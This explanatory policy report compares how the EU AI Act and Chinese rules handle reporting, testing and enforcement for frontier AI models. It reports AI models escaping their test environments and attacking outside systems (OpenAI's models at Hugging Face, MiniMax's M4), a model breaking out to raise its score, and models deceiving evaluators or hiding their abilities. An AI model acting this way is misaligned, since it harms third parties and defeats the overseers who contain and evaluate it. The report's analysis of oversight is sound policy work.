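| What the model helped cause | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
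| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the timeline, the harm, the model's role and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

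These rules cover much more than California's SB 53. A lab must report stolen model weights to the AI Office within five days, even if the theft hasn't harmed anyone yet. The break-in at Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold, looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. OpenAI realised on July 20 that its models were responsible, so its report would have been due by July 25 if the rules apply to models being tested.

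The Act's own definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report stolen weights until they cause one of the other harms in the table.

To make reporting less risky, the Code states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". This gives companies much less protection than a safe harbour would, because the Commission can still use the report to investigate and fine them.

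### What officials can demand

Article 91 lets the Commission require a company to hand over documents and answer questions. Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the answers aren't enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how officials can test a model. They can ask for the source code, the model weights and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The company may not impose technical limits that seriously obstruct the test. Officials can also make it switch off any logging of what they do, which would keep their questions secret. CAISI and UK AISI have to negotiate for this kind of access.

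If officials find a problem, Article 93 lets the Commission order the company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an urgent case, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings, but it must first make a preliminary finding that the company broke the Act and show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. This test is clearer than the one Anthropic faced under the June export controls. But the regulation sets no time limit on the block, so a company could lose sales for months because of a finding that turned out to be wrong.

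The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers. Before the Commission issues a fine, the company can see the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond.

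The procedure creates a new problem for anyone who volunteers information, because outside lawyers and experts for the company under investigation can usually read the whole file, including documents from its competitors. If Amazon had sent the Commission its report on the weakness in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's outside experts could have examined and challenged the evidence. That would have been fairer than what happened in Washington, but Amazon might have been less willing to share its findings.

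The AI Office can also learn of violations from people outside company management. It has opened a confidential channel where people who work with AI developers can report them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on the most serious risks.

### The 2026 amendments

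EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. But it didn't change Articles 51 to 55, which set out what a frontier developer must notify, test or report. According to PPC Land, the Commission already had to wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules against models that were on the market before August 2025.

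The amendments made minor changes to enforcement. The Commission can no longer make a code of practice generally valid across the EU, so it can't use that power to make this Code binding on companies such as Meta. The AI Office must also receive "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget process.

The amendments also let officials inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. These powers apply to AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, but not to the model itself. Officials investigating a breach involving the chatbot might come across evidence about the model, but they couldn't use an inspection just to check how a lab contains its most dangerous tests. Most of those tests probably also take place in the United States.

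### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told EU officials about the summer's breakouts before the public learned of them. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said on July 31 that both companies had informed the Commission privately. OpenAI can't have told the Commission long before the public, because it disclosed the incident publicly a day after connecting its models to the attack on Hugging Face.

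The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers. Zhang Ying (2026), in an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, wrote that more than 30 companies received requests. The Commission didn't publish a list of recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had not sent requests to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

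Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

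On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officials can demand documents and test models without formal proceedings, so opening proceedings would mainly be a first step towards a fine.

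### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. Zhang argues that together these exempt developers from the duties to evaluate, secure and report on unreleased models. Legal experts raised the same doubt about the Commission's inquiry in October.

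The Commission's likely answer, according to Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this view some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. The duty to notify can also begin before the model exists. Companies that signed the Code accepted that they should manage risks before release, although the Code can't extend the Act's scope.

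The Commission's case is probably strongest on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved. The GPT-5.6 family had been on general sale for a week when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a special version with some safeguards disabled. But Article 55 requires adversarial testing of models like this one, and it would be strange to require such tests without requiring companies to run them safely. The case is much weaker for the other model, which only OpenAI's staff could use.

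Both companies also have a defence based on timing. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not issue fines until August 2, 2026, after the incidents. A court might not allow a fine for something a company did in July. The Commission could avoid this problem by showing that the companies' precautions were still inadequate in August.

Lawmakers had a good reason for the exemption, because universities and start-ups would struggle to experiment if every prototype needed a risk report. That reason doesn't apply to a model that is attacking other people's computers. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for research that stays inside the lab and end it once a model gets unauthorised access to an outside system. EU officials would still learn little about dangerous models that stay contained. California officials may know more about those models, because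 SB 53 requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

### Can the AI Office use what it receives?

In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. UK AISI, which has no law to enforce, reached a similar size within six months of its launch. If ten companies each released four models above the threshold every year, the AI Office would receive 40 full Model Reports a year, or one for each member of its safety staff. Even with updates and incident reports, it can probably read everything it receives.

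Testing the models would be much harder, because a good test of hacking or biological skills takes specialists, computing power and weeks of work. The EU also has no intelligence agency like the NSA or GCHQ to help. The Commission can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control (European Commission). The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, but most of its members have other jobs.

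The Commission could also hire outside testers, but many of the best, including METR and Apollo Research, already work with the labs. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with the company over at least the previous 12 months when judging the expert's independence. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify a tester, but officials could have to choose between the most experienced testers and the most independent ones.

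Security is harder to judge from outside because the Commission has published little about how the AI Office would guard something as valuable as a frontier model's weights. The regulation does require appointed experts to protect what they see. But with its logs switched off, a company might not notice a spy using an official's stolen password to copy the model. The AI Office could reduce the danger by leaving the weights on the company's servers and having someone both sides trust keep the logs.

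UK AISI has so far shown more technical ability than the AI Office, which has published nothing comparable to the institute's investigation of Claude Mythos 5. But the AI Office has legal powers that UK AISI lacks. It could demand more information and threaten a fine when OpenAI and Anthropic gave it too little, while UK AISI could only wait after Anthropic left it out of testing in September.

The AI Office's legal right to access a model depends on the company wanting to sell it in Europe. A model available only to American organisations, as Claude Mythos 5.1 was at its launch, would probably stay outside the Act until Europeans could use it. An American export control could also forbid a lab from giving European officials the access they demand, and the lab would have to break one law or the other. Earlier in the year, the EU's cybersecurity agency could try Mythos only because Anthropic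 had offered it access.

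## How Chinese developers report to the state

In China, a company must assess the safety of an AI chatbot and file the results with the government before offering the chatbot to the public, whereas the EU may not receive a full report until after a model's release. The Chinese assessment mostly checks whether a chatbot produces forbidden content. No published rule seems to require a developer to tell officials that its model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers.

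### What a company has to file

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to make a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies file through the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services, including DeepSeek's, had completed the process, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

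Each company has to submit a safety assessment report with its filing. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, first published instructions for the report in February 2024, in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. A fuller national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the filing process, so a company would be unwise to ignore it.

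The standard requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and to update them every month. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must contain none of these risks.

| Category of risk | Kinds of risk | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, separatism or terrorism | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
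| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes. By this count, the test is less political than its reputation suggests. But the standard also requires a list of banned keywords, at least 200 for each risk in the first category and only 100 for each kind of discrimination. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, says the CAC's main aim was to keep AI from disrupting China's existing controls on online content.

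A company has to write at least 500 questions that its chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set has to include questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by having its chatbot refuse every political question.

None of the 31 risks mentions weapons, hacking or loss of human control. A tester could put a question about nerve agents under "endangering national security", but would learn only whether the model gave a forbidden answer, not whether the answer would work. A model that could produce working instructions for a nerve agent would pass as long as it refused to give them, even if its weights were open and users could remove the safeguards.

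The pass mark is also poorly suited to catastrophic risks. If a company used exactly 2,000 questions, its model could fail all 50 on terrorism and extremism and still score 97.5%. Averaging across questions is reasonable when the risk is an occasional offensive reply, but a single accurate answer could be enough for someone building a weapon.

The 2025 standard defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public, so it doesn't cover a model that only a lab's own staff use. After an important update, it calls for the company to repeat the assessment in-house. The 2024 document included an instruction to pay close attention to long-term risks, but the main requirements of the 2025 standard don't.

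### The move towards frontier risks

Chinese officials have become much more interested in catastrophic risks since they designed this system. In September 2025, TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to its list of risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). China Daily reported that the framework warned that society could lose control over knowledge of these weapons and of missiles, partly because companies train models on broad collections of text that may include the basic science. The framework also added a principle that AI must remain under human control.

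Version 3.0 followed on September 14, 2026. The committee wrote it under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, according to the state news site 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for research into common rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. It also warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or launch cyberattacks without being asked. One of its examples is a model that broke out of its test environment and into outside systems to improve its score. This example closely matches OpenAI's account of the break-in at Hugging Face, though the passage doesn't name the company.

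The framework grades risks partly by where people use an AI system and how many of them use it. That works well for a medical chatbot but could easily understate the danger of an unreleased model, which may have very few users.

Neither version is binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told China Daily that regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they oversee companies (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). One of version 3.0's advisers told 央广网, the state broadcaster's site, that the framework combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same article, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical support centre said that models' safety guardrails still lacked routine professional testing, which was urgently needed.

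The government also issued several other AI rules and policies in 2026, but none of them seems to have filled this gap:

- In May, the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy on AI agents, described in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026).
- Regulators banned AI romantic partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from the Beijing research organisation Concordia AI.
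- Enforcement increased, driven by rules on labelling AI-generated content and by new rules for particular industries (China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026)).

A revision of the Cybersecurity Law also mentions AI but creates no new binding duties for developers, AI Safety in China reported.

The framework could still lead to binding requirements. Sheehan writes that version 2.0 became a roadmap for new technical standards, many of them led by a new TC260 working group on AI safety. The filing test similarly went from a technical document to a national standard in just over a year. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that in November 2026 officials were preparing safety standards covering AI from development to deployment but had given no timetable. Standards that applied during development could cover models before their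 public release.

### Would an AI accident have to be reported?

China's cybersecurity incident rules have much shorter deadlines than California's or the EU's. Since November 1, 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour.

The Chinese rules cover harm to networks and data from many causes, so they would probably apply if an AI agent broke into a Chinese company and did serious damage. But the duty to report falls on the operator of the damaged network. If a Chinese lab's model attacked another company, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the victim would have to report it, but the lab might not have to unless its own systems had also suffered serious harm. A test showing that a model could carry out such an attack would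 not count as an incident under the rules.

In September 2025, TC260 also adopted a guide to security emergencies in generative AI services. It explains how to classify and grade incidents and what to do at each stage, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. But the guide doesn't explicitly address frontier risks, and it is guidance with no penalties of its own.

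Software flaws have a separate reporting channel. A 2021 rule requires makers of network products to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days of learning of them. If a lab's model found a flaw in another company's program, that requirement would apply to the program's maker. The ministry would then learn of the flaw, but not necessarily of the model that found it.

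MiniMax's new model, M4, is an example of what these rules could miss. In December 2026, the company announced that M4 could break published encryption schemes with no publicly known break, find serious unknown flaws in widely used code, and combine flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), MiniMax strengthened its defences and left some of these abilities out of the public version. It planned to offer them separately to a few approved research institutions in China.

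The four-hour deadline would apply only if the tests had caused serious harm, and the filing assessment doesn't cover hacking ability. MiniMax may well have briefed officials first, but probably not because either rule required it.

### Who tests for dangerous capabilities?

Much of the published Chinese testing for abilities that could cause catastrophes comes from research organisations. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institution, released a large study of Chinese and Western models in July 2025. It covered hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, deception, self-replication, automated AI research, and collusion between AI systems. For each danger, the researchers set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark intolerable risk.

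No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or automated AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. These results came a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the finding on hacking is out of date.

Concordia AI tracks leading models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. It launched a second version in July 2026. The following month, AI Safety in China (2026) reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. These findings are much more worrying than the laboratory's a year earlier, although the two use different scales. The indices also don't measure probability, so a severalfold rise doesn't mean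 that a disaster has become several times as likely.

State-backed testers have begun to test for similar risks. In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, added frontier risks to a safety benchmark that had focused on harmful content, attacks on models and safe use in applications (AI Safety in China). In July, the authorities started work on another benchmark, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and false answers as the concerns that benchmark addresses.

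### How findings could reach officials

CAICT has the clearest route to officials because it works for a ministry. It also has influence over companies through its leading role in an AI industry alliance, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has government backing, but this doesn't show which officials read its results or whether they receive more than the public does. Concordia AI publishes its findings, so officials can read them without special arrangement.

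Companies and officials also meet when they write standards. The organisations that drafted the 2025 filing standard included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, alongside the national cybersecurity emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. An engineer could mention an alarming test result at such a meeting long before any rule required a report. Companies also help write the standard they have to meet, much as American labs are drafting their own scale for jailbreaks.

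The security services may learn the most from developers. Sheehan writes that the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. The ministry may therefore have the same conflict of interest over unpatched flaws as the NSA. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, which gives officials a strong basis for demanding a lab's findings.

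### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China has no single public body that tests frontier models as CAISI and UK AISI do. The closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives its Chinese name, whose literal translation includes "research network".

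Sheehan traces the origins of China's AI safety institute to 2024, when the United States was preparing to host a new network of government AI safety institutes. People involved in international AI policy told China it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about safety pressed the government to create one, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The government eventually chose an association of existing organisations, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The association isn't formally part of the government, but Sheehan and others heard that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

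AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes CnAISDA as more of an "engagement platform than a supervision system", designed mainly to represent China abroad. Its members do important testing, but it is unclear whether the association has any power beyond what they have. A foreign official could reasonably ask the association how Chinese experts test models, but would have no reason to assume it had seen a particular company's results.

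*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the institute's creation as a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. The institute gives Chinese safety researchers an official setting for raising catastrophic risks with foreign counterparts, which could matter if China and another government ever agreed to compare their tests.

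### What isn't public

Companies' assessment reports to the CAC don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether officials ask for more than the standard requires. A regulator that worries about models deceiving evaluators might well ask a leading lab about hacking or weapons during the filing process. It is also unclear whether any agency tests unreleased models without their safeguards, or whether officials have ever delayed a release because of a dangerous capability.

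This silence is weak evidence that nothing is shared. The US government hasn't published its nuclear tests of Claude either, and outsiders know about them mainly because Anthropic chose to announce the partnership. A Chinese lab with a similar arrangement might not be free to mention it. Foreign governments can test Chinese models that are available abroad, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, but they can't test the abilities that MiniMax is reserving for Chinese institutions.
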